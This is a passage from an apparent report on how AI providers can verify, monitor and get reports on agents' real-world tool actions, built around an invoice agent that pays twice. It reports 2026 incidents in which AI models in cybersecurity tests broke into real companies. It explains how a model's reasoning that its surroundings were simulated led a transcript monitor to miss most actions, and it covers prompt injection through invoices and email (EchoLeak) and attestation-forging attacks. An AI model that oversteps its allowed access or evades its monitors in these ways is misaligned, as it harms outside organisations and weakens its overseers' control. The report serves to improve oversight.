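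The model itself can now run in a TEE with fairly little loss of throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips and under 10% on ordinary processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with a careful setup, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so the lower figure may be a best case.

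None of the four vendors in Ansari's review offers attested model runs through its public interface, which Ansari attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology. Attested runs would also add little information about off-platform actions. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that work on the H100 has mostly been about keeping data secret while the model runs, not about the integrity or origin of tool calls.

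### Forged attestations

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it, and researchers repeatedly forged attestations in 2025 and 2026. An integrator with a forged attestation could run a tool server that hides payments while presenting the measurement of a version that reports them.

Some of these attacks need only software. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) forged attestations on two generations of AMD server chips. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, which AMD's protection is supposed to guard against. The attack took at most 25 milliseconds and always worked. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another attack on AMD chips that has the same result but also requires control of the server's start-up firmware. The Hacker News's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)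 reports that AMD listed a firmware fix dated August 12 and planned to send server makers a further update in December.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement about any program on any machine. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running the work without protection. According to SecurityWeek, two earlier attacks of this type, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older kind of memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) then forged Intel attestations with $159 worth of parts and brief access to the server.

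Intel and AMD both say that attacks like TEE.fail are outside what their protection covers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel can't fix the memory encryption with a software update, and AMD plans no firmware update.

An attacker can also divert the connection to a different machine without tampering with the attested one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine attestation while the client's data went to another machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) gives a more favorable assessment of methods that tie the attestation to the server's certificate.

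For the invoice firm, the risk depends largely on where the tool server runs. If the server is on the firm's own premises, the firm controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building, so an auditor who distrusts the firm shouldn't rely on the attestation. If it is on a large cloud company's machine, the firm controls none of these and would need an accomplice inside that company. The auditor therefore has to know where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest location checks or lists of approved processors, and *TEE Anchor* adds proof of which organisation holds the machine. With cloud hosting, the auditor trusts the cloud company instead of the integrator. That seems reasonable for supplier payments, which a cloud company has little reason to hide, but it is less reasonable where a government could be involved. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate if the company running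 the model has a state's resources.

### Proof that a page came from the bank

The firm could also prove to the provider what the bank's website returned, but it would need more than a saved copy of the reply. Ordinary encrypted web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which both ends hold the same secret keys, so the firm could write a false reply and encrypt it exactly as the bank would.

TLSNotary, a protocol for what its users call web proofs, brings in a third party, the notary. (DECO, an academic protocol, splits the keys in a similar way.) Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe how it works:

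1. The firm and the notary open the connection to the bank together. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The bank replies as usual. Only the firm can read the reply.
3. The notary signs a commitment, similar to a hash, to the exchange it helped to encrypt.
4. The firm shows the provider the parts it chooses, such as the amount, and can hide its password.
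5. The provider checks those parts against the notary's signature and the bank's certificate.

The bank doesn't have to change anything, a large advantage over receipts that it would have to sign. But the provider must trust the notary, because a firm that ran the notary itself could sign a conversation that never took place. The provider should therefore choose the notary or require several. It can also ask for one that runs in a TEE, which added about 12% to the time in Grigor and colleagues' tests. Finally, the provider must trust the bank's website to be accurate.

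Grigor and colleagues measured how much the proofs slow down calls to language models. The first call in a conversation usually took 15% to 80% longer than without a proof. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 1.8 to 2.5 seconds. The harness resends a growing conversation each time, so by the 32nd call the total time was about two to eight times normal. A bank's reply is usually short and wouldn't have this problem. A faster method, which adds at most about 20%, sends the traffic through a TEE that attests what passed. That machine handles the text unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend the method only for data that isn't sensitive.

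They also built a trading agent that attaches a web proof of the model's reply to each decision. Each decision, including its proof, took 5.8 seconds on average. An integrator could attach such proofs for a bank that wants evidence of what the model proposed, without waiting for providers to sign tool calls.

In the double payment, the first connection timed out before the bank's reply arrived, so the firm had no confirmation to prove. The second returned a genuine "paid" reply. A provider that received a web proof of that reply would count one payment. A web proof of the account statement, fetched a minute later, would show both. But the firm decides when to fetch the statement and which lines to reveal, so it could present one from 10:02:10, between the two payments, or hide the second line. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that someone can reuse an old proof and that whoever runs the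 agent can choose which outputs to show. They suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random values to show that a proof is recent. The provider could also require every line for the whole day.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a calculation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a known program produced a certain output without revealing the program's private inputs. The prover rewrites the program as a long series of simple arithmetic steps, runs it, and computes a short proof that every step was correct. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker or a notary.

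Producing the proof is very slow. Grigor and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 100 to 10,000 times the calculation itself. A proof for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters, took about 15 seconds. For language models, Basu reports that zkAgent needs minutes per query and that zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. No vendor in Ansari's review offers such proofs, and Ansari's rating implies that they are roughly five to ten years away.

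Proofs of small calculations are more realistic. The invoice firm could prove that the day's payments added up to less than 20,000 euros without naming its suppliers. But the proof covers only the list that the firm supplies. If that list came from the firm's harness log, the double payment would count once and the proof would be valid for the wrong total. The firm could fix this by using the figures from the bank's statement and proving their origin with a web proof.

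Basu's main objection to zero-knowledge proofs for agents is that a model can run correctly and still give a wrong answer. The objection also applies to signed calls, attested software and web proofs. Suppose a model reads a supplier's invoice for 480 euros as 4,800. The provider signs the call, an attested tool server sends the order unchanged, and the bank pays once. A web proof of the bank statement then confirms the amount, so every check succeeds even though the firm has paid ten times what it owed.

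## Real-time monitoring and tools run by the provider

Signatures and proofs can confirm that a payment went through as ordered, but they can't stop a payment that should never have been made. To stop one, software or a person has to judge the action before it takes effect. The provider can do this for whatever passes through its servers, and it can see more actions by supplying more of the software that carries them out.

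### What a live monitor can stop

Real-time monitoring, as Chan and colleagues propose it, means checking an agent's activity as it happens so that someone can flag or block problems. The provider's monitor can read everything in the harness's requests, including the integrator's instructions and the results of earlier calls. It can also read the model's new tool call before the provider sends it. If the provider withholds the call, the harness can't run it. After sending the call, the provider can't take it back and can only refuse the session's next request.

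Chan and colleagues expect the monitor to work best for clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or how much it may do, because the monitor has to act immediately. The monitor could also hold an unusually large transaction until the provider confirms that the user approves, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

None of this would catch the double payment. The proposed payment matches an invoice in the conversation and is below the firm's limit, so the monitor lets the call through. The provider can next intervene when the harness returns "paid", but by then the bank has paid twice. If the result had read "no reply, sent again, paid", the monitor could have flagged a possible duplicate and the firm could have asked for its money back. But the integrator's software writes that text, and the monitor has no other evidence of what the call did.

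A monitor can work without storing any data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping the chats. Not storing data matters to customers whose contracts forbid the provider from retaining it. The monitor can still follow a single conversation, because the harness resends the history with every request.

Some problems are visible only across many agents, so a monitor must keep some data between requests to detect them. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that collude to keep prices high, which a monitor might detect from prices that move together. In invoice processing, a fraudster might pose as a large supplier and send 300 firms new bank details. Each firm would see one routine change. A provider that served 200 of them could notice 200 agents entering the same account number within a day, even if it stored only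 a count for each account number and no conversations. No single firm could notice this, so providers have good reason to run monitors even where integrators run their own.

### Telemetry from the provider's own software

The provider can see more when the harness is its own product and sends back telemetry (data about the program's own operation). Claude Code shows what such a program can observe. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, it can only read files by default and must ask a person before changing code or systems, though users can give standing permission for routine tasks. It also has an auto mode, in which a model called a classifier allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows that action. After a block, the agent can try something else, and after three blocks in a row, the program asks the user.

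Software in this position can record whether an action ran, whether a person approved it individually or had approved all such actions in advance, and which error code came back. It can also identify which requests belong to one session, which let Anthropic follow whole sessions in its study of agent autonomy. The provider doesn't necessarily receive all of these records. For example, a customer may collect Claude Code's data in Honeycomb.

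When the program hands work to another program, its telemetry doesn't cover what the second program does. If Claude Code ran the invoice firm's payment script, the telemetry could include the command and the output "paid", but not the retry inside the script. The only sign of the retry would be that a payment took more than half a minute. The customer can also alter the program or replace it with a different harness, because it runs on the customer's machine. A firm that builds its own invoice agent, as in the example, sends the provider no telemetry.

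### Tools on the provider's servers

A provider can also carry out the actions itself. With hosted code execution, it runs programs that the model writes. With a hosted connector, the provider's server sends the model's call to an outside tool server and collects the reply, without going through the integrator's harness. With a managed agent, the provider runs the harness too. How much each adds depends on which program contains the faulty retry:

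| What the provider runs | What it can record of the double payment |
| --- | --- |
| Only the model | One proposal and the result "paid" |
| A connector to the firm's tool server | One request to the tool server and its reply, "paid" |
| The whole harness, with payments still going through the firm's tool server | The full session, including any refusals and approvals, but still one request and one "paid" |
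| Code that contacts the bank directly | Two orders, one timeout and one confirmation |

A connector protects the provider against a harness that changes the amount or returns a made-up result. It protects less against the firm, which also runs the tool server and can make up the result there. A provider can vet tool servers in advance. Anthropic, for example, requires tools in its reviewed directory to meet its security, safety and compatibility standards. A reviewer might notice that a payment tool retries without an idempotency key. But the review happens before the payment, so it can't show how many orders went out on a given day.

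Even when the provider's own code contacts the bank, the provider sees only the bank's reply, as the integrator did when its code made the call. If the request times out, the provider cannot tell whether the money moved, and it would miss an order that the network delivered twice.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In several incidents in 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real outside organisations. The incidents show how people discover the real-world effects of an agent's actions, and how long it takes. They are weak evidence of how often customers' agents take such action, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally come with the models.

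| Incident | Who noticed the effect first | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | A few days, and nine days before OpenAI made the connection |
| A Claude model published a harmful package in a public software registry | The registry's automatic defences | About an hour |
| Claude models entered other organisations' systems | Anthropic, by searching stored transcripts | Roughly three months for the earliest case found in July, and about seven for one from January |
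| Agents in a UK government test targeted real people and software projects | The testers' general network monitoring | Up to three days |

In the first case, OpenAI was in much the same position as a provider that hosts every tool. It ran the models, the containers that executed their commands and the server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several early signs. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, another alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

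Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had recognised that the attacker was an autonomous agent but didn't know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. After a further internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

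Redwood Research found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, so the transcripts were not a fully reliable record of what ran, either.

Anthropic's incidents more closely resemble the case of a provider whose customer runs the tools, because an outside partner had built the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same command could therefore be part of a harmless exercise or an attack on a real company, depending on how the partner's machines were connected.

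Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. In August, Anthropic found the January incident among transcripts that the review had missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe, according to Anthropic's September alignment assessment.

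The first three incidents took a day to find once somebody searched for them. They had gone undetected for so long because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic could still find them later because it had kept the transcripts. If a monitor stores nothing, the provider cannot go back and look for incidents it missed.

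In the UK test, the testers had given the agents internet access on purpose, not through a network misconfiguration. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. AISI contained the incident within about an hour. It had no real-time monitor on the agents themselves and has since begun to add one.

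Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's to a testing partner that mistakenly gave the model internet access. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its models had entered three companies' servers in May.

### Replaying the break-ins through Anthropic's monitors

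For its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of its four incidents. The table compares Claude Code's auto mode, which runs in real time, with a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the later monitor would have flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
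| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Only passages in which the model itself noted the harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the later monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. A monitor may therefore do better without the agent's own account of what it is doing.

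The research model's case is the most relevant to off-platform actions. The monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests it may be "hard to determine from the transcript alone that any harm was caused".

Tool results can still contain useful evidence of whether a system is real. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its incident one at a time, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. A monitor could use the same clues, but only if the integrator passes on detailed results.

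Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks did better than either of these monitors. They would have blocked all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Even when they scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic also reports that the live monitor it built after the incidents catches such behaviour reliably. This monitor blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

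These results are encouraging for detecting attacks, which look suspicious in the text. They are less encouraging for detecting a duplicate payment by the invoice agent, whose conversation is the same whether the bank pays once or twice. Anthropic ran these replays on sessions it knew to be harmful, so they don't measure how often the monitors would interrupt legitimate work.

### Combining the service's view with the provider's

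Services can monitor effects directly. The software registry removed the harmful package without access to the model's instructions. In the UK case, an open-source maintainer rejected a malicious code change that an agent had proposed. Chan and colleagues point out that services have their own reason to keep logs, which help them prevent abuse. But the organisations that noticed nothing until Anthropic called show that many services can't be relied on to detect an intrusion.

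In the invoice case, the bank could hold the second order because it has the same payee and amount as one from 34 seconds earlier, but it can't tell an accidental duplicate from the payment of a second invoice for the same sum. The provider has the conversation, which shows that the model proposed one payment for one invoice. If both orders carried the session identifier and the tool call number, the bank could ask the provider how many payments the model had proposed under that number. The provider would answer that there was only one, which would justify stopping the second order.

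Sharing alerts alone would achieve less. The provider's monitor raised no alert about the payment, so the provider would have had nothing to send. The two companies would exchange information only if the bank's check for duplicates flagged the payment. To catch errors that look normal to both companies, they would have to compare their ordinary records, which would mean exchanging much more data.

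If the provider discovers a problem too late to withhold the call, it could still help by sending an alert. For example, if the agent pays an invoice and a later request reveals that the invoice contained planted instructions, the provider could warn the bank while there is still time to recall the money. But the provider would need to know which bank to warn, and the tool call may not identify the bank.

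Companies already share some findings at their own discretion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company passes intelligence from its misuse investigations to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The Hugging Face case suggests that faster sharing could save days, because the two companies linked their investigations on the same day they compared credentials. An agent identifier probably wouldn't have helped, because those agents used other people's credentials and outside relays, and their requests wouldn't have carried a label from OpenAI's harness. Investigators would still have to match whatever traces the agents left.

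### Delays, false alarms and partial views

To block an action, the provider has to hold the call until its check is finished. Simple rules, like those Aegis applies, take only milliseconds to check. A language model that reads a long session takes longer, and a person who has to approve a payment may take hours. The provider could release each call immediately and check it in parallel, but then it could stop only later calls, not a payment that has already gone through. A reasonable compromise is to hold only calls that would be hard to undo.

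Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance. At the 1.2% measured for Aegis, a firm that pays forty suppliers a day would have a legitimate payment stopped about every two days. In Anthropic's broad search, the initial scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review, and the whole search led to the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. That scan looked only for signs of internet access, and Claude did the closer review, so the search mostly used computing time. But a live monitor that stopped every session with such signs would make many agents useless.

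False alarms can also lead users to move their work to systems the provider can't monitor. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider could monitor its work. Staff can also dismiss genuine alarms. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

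Hosted tools create a different problem by making the integrator depend on one company. If the invoice firm moves its payments to the provider's servers, the provider may hold the firm's bank credentials, keep the record of what happened and decide which payments go out. An outage or a mistaken block could then stop the firm's payments, and switching to another provider would mean rebuilding that part of the agent. An auditor would gain a log that the firm can't edit, but the provider could edit it, which is a drawback if the auditor is investigating whether the provider's own retry code caused a duplicate payment.

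No provider sees the whole session if an agent uses models from several companies. Suppose one provider's model reads incoming invoices and another's proposes payments. A fraudster plants an instruction in an invoice, and the first model passes on a summary with the fraudster's account number. The first provider can see the planted text but not the resulting payment, and the second sees only a payment that looks ordinary. A shared session identifier could help them connect the two records, but only if they had a reason to look and permission to exchange data.

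The integrator runs the harness, so it can monitor such an agent as a whole. The UK institute's test included models from several developers. Its investigators could trace 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the institute ran the machines and kept the transcripts for both models. A provider or auditor could get the same overview of a customer's agent only from the customer.

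## Reporting effects and incidents back to the provider

When a provider can't observe the effect of a tool call, an integrator, a service or an affected person can describe it to the provider in an effect report. A tool result goes back to the model promptly so that the agent can continue, but the sender of an effect report can wait until they have checked a bank statement or heard a complaint.

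### What an effect report should contain

An effect report needs at least six items: the tool call's identifier, whether the call ran, its final arguments, the outcome, whether anyone has reversed the action, and any harm. For the double payment, the invoice firm might send two versions of this report. Its harness would send the first automatically after receiving "paid", and a clerk would send the second the next morning, after comparing the day's payments with the bank statement.

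| Item | Automatic report | Corrected report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call identifier | Session 7f3a, tool call 19 | Session 7f3a, tool call 19 |
| Did it run? | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Final arguments | 4,800 euros to this supplier for this invoice | The same in both orders |
| Outcome | Paid | Bank paid 9,600 euros in total |
| Reversal | None | Firm has asked the supplier to return 4,800 euros |
| Harm | None known | Firm is short of 4,800 euros until the refund arrives |

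The automatic report gives the provider almost no new information, because the provider already had the word "paid". Even a report from the tool server couldn't have confirmed that the bank executed the first order. A report should therefore also include the sender's source for the outcome, so the provider can tell a copied tool result from a checked bank statement. The sender also needs a way to correct a report later.

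Reports about calls that never ran are useful too. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample of tool calls took place, and a report of whether each trade was executed would have settled that.

The provider can match reports against its own records in both directions. If a proposed payment has no report, the harness may have dropped the call or the integrator may not have answered. If a report doesn't match any proposal, another program may have used the agent's credentials. Zhao requires similar two-way matching before an auditor accepts a claim that every external action is logged, but the provider's list of proposals isn't the kind of independent record Zhao has in mind. Because the integrator writes the report, the provider might also ask for the bank's signed receipt when an action is important.

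### Every effect, a random sample or incidents only

Suppose a provider's customers make 10 million tool calls a month. If 2% of calls go wrong in a minor way, such as saving a file in the wrong folder, and one in 100,000 does serious harm, that makes 200,000 minor errors and 100 serious harms a month.

The provider could ask integrators for a report on every tool call. Integrators would have to automate nearly all of these reports, since none would pay people to check every outcome. Their software often has only the result the tool returned, so the provider would mostly get copies of results it already has.

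With a random sample, integrators can afford to check each outcome properly. If the provider picks 10,000 calls, about 200 will contain a minor error, and the provider can estimate the error rate at roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. The sample is much worse at finding serious harm. With a harm rate *p* of 1 in 100,000 and *n* = 10,000 calls, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 9.5%.

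In about nine months out of ten, the provider would find no serious harm even though 100 cases had occurred. At the usual 95% confidence level, a sample with no cases rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. The provider would need to sample about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. To measure the rate to within 20%, it would need nearly 10 million, or almost every call that month.

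The provider can find more of the harms by sampling the calls most likely to cause them. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, which would be 80,000 of the 10 million. If all 100 serious harms came from those calls, a sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 12 of the harms. The provider would have to recognise irreversible calls in advance, and the invoice payment might not count as one, since a supplier can return money.

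The provider has to choose which calls to sample, ideally after they have run, so that integrators can't treat those calls more carefully. Any sample also depends on the integrators' answers. If they didn't answer for half of the 200 calls with minor errors, the measured error rate would fall from 2% to about 1%.

Reporting only incidents takes the least work. A person who notices a serious harm can report it whether or not the call was in a sample. But this depends on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to the agent and taking the trouble to report it.

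### What drug and device reporting suggests

Medicine has long experience with this kind of reporting. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported with the number found by other methods. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. For serious reactions in general practice, the median was still 80%.

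If integrators reported serious harms as rarely as doctors report side effects, the provider would hear of about six of the 100 each month. That is still far better than the random sample, which would usually contain none. But the provider couldn't tell from six reports whether there had been six harms or 600. Incident reports are therefore better used to discover kinds of harm, and random samples to measure the rates of frequent errors.

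The comparison with medicine is loose. A duplicate payment leaves a clear trace in a ledger, whereas a doctor may not suspect that a drug caused a patient's headache. But the effects of an agent's badly worded email may also be hard to trace to their cause.

Medical device manufacturers are a closer parallel to model providers. The US General Accounting Office found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Manufacturers had to report problems they learned of, but hospitals had no such duty. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would require integrators to report incidents to the model's provider.

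Public databases can't make up for missing reports to the provider. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing AI incident databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. Two of the best known draw on news articles, which are unlikely to cover a double payment of 4,800 euros.

The design of a reporting scheme can encourage more reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing people who report, and require the removal of identifying details.

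### Who informs whom under the EU AI Act

The AI Act creates a chain of reports for high-risk AI systems, which include hiring systems but probably not an agent that pays invoices. Suppose a software company builds a hiring agent on another company's model and sells it to an employer, and the agent sends rejection letters in a way that breaks discrimination law.

The Act's definition of "provider" includes whoever develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The software company, the integrator in this example, is therefore the provider of the hiring system. The employer is the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The company that makes the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, which is a separate role with separate duties. The chain for the hiring system runs as follows:

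1. **Logs.** Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes, which include identifying risks and helping the software company monitor the system after sale. Articles 19 and 26 require the software company and the employer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
2. **Monitoring.** The employer monitors the system and informs the software company where relevant. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the software company must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Those data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources.
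3. **Notice of an incident.** If the employer identifies a serious incident, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires it to inform the software company immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
4. **Official report.** The software company reports to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days after the software company or, where applicable, the employer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.
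5. **Investigation.** The software company assesses the risk and corrects the problem. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has informed the authorities.

The chain doesn't include the model's maker. The maker might learn of the incident in step 5 if the software company asks for its records, but the Act doesn't require the software company to ask. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies, but its purpose is to give the software company information and technical access from the model's maker. The companies could add a clause on reporting incidents to the maker.

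If an employer builds its own hiring agent, it becomes both provider and deployer. In step 3, it would then be informing itself.

The chain also misses many events. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The discriminatory rejections could qualify, but a refundable overpayment of 4,800 euros probably wouldn't, even if the Act treated the invoice agent as high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the duty to report depends on harm, not on whether someone has compromised the system. A hijacked agent that hasn't yet caused such harm doesn't trigger it.

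According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26 prescribe no fields for tool calls or delegation. An attacker may also plant instructions gradually, so the six-month minimum retention period could end before anyone recognises the attack.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability as two aims of incident reporting. The reports go to authorities, so the model's maker would get an early warning only if an authority passed them on.

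### The delayed dates

Most of the duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classification, logging and deployers to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, and their start date is still 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue its template for monitoring plans, which leaves companies three months to use it before the first deadline.

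If the employer starts using the hiring agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### What the model's maker must report

Article 55 of the Act puts a separate duty on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

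This duty has applied since August 2025, so the delay to the high-risk rules doesn't affect it. In the hiring case, the model's maker could have to report an incident that no one is required to tell it about.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to narrow this gap. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider it the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on incident reporting. It asks signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research, and to help downstream companies, users and others report incidents by telling them which reporting channels exist. A model's maker could meet this second request with a web form and a paragraph in its documentation, and a downstream company would still be free not to use the form.

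The code also calls for a reconstruction of the events that led to the incident and an analysis of its causes. The maker can supply the model's part from its own records, but it would need the integrator's logs to show what the agent did. The code doesn't oblige the integrator to hand them over unless the integrator has agreed to do so by contract.

If one company makes both the model and the system, the gap largely disappears, because the company would hear from deployers directly as the system's provider. The Digital Omnibus sends reports of serious incidents involving most such systems to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

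### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states regulate the developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares their reporting rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the audits.

| Law | Main duty of interest here | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
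| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |

California sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. A faulty payment agent would rarely come close to this threshold, even if the same fault affected hundreds of firms.

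The duties fall on developers, and none of them requires an integrator to tell the developer what an agent did. A short deadline such as New York's 72 hours doesn't help while a developer is unaware of an incident. The Illinois audits could show whether a developer properly handles the reports it receives. But the auditor will have the same gaps in its evidence as the developer unless it also gets records from integrators or services.

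Developers don't publish much about the effects of their models either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the use and impact of models after release were among the least disclosed areas. The index measures what companies publish, so it doesn't show how much they know. But a provider that receives a report about a model's effects may not share it with anyone else.

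### The records an investigator would need

After someone reports that an agent caused harm, investigators still have to find out why. Ezell and colleagues group possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from how a company trained and built the agent; contextual factors come from its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors are failures such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. The double payment would mainly be due to contextual factors, since the model proposed the right payment and the tool sent it twice.

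To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into a short report and fuller records that companies keep in case investigators ask:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software |
| The system | Exact model and system version, and links to public documentation | Training details and a log of changes |
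| The tools | Name, version and what the tool can do | Each call, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool's state before and after a call is the most useful item for off-platform actions, because the provider's own records never include it. If the invoice firm recorded its account balance before and after the call, an investigator would see that 9,600 euros had left the account. Other payments around the same time could also change the balance, so the individual lines on the account statement would be better evidence.

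EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators can miss without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two explanations could require different fixes.

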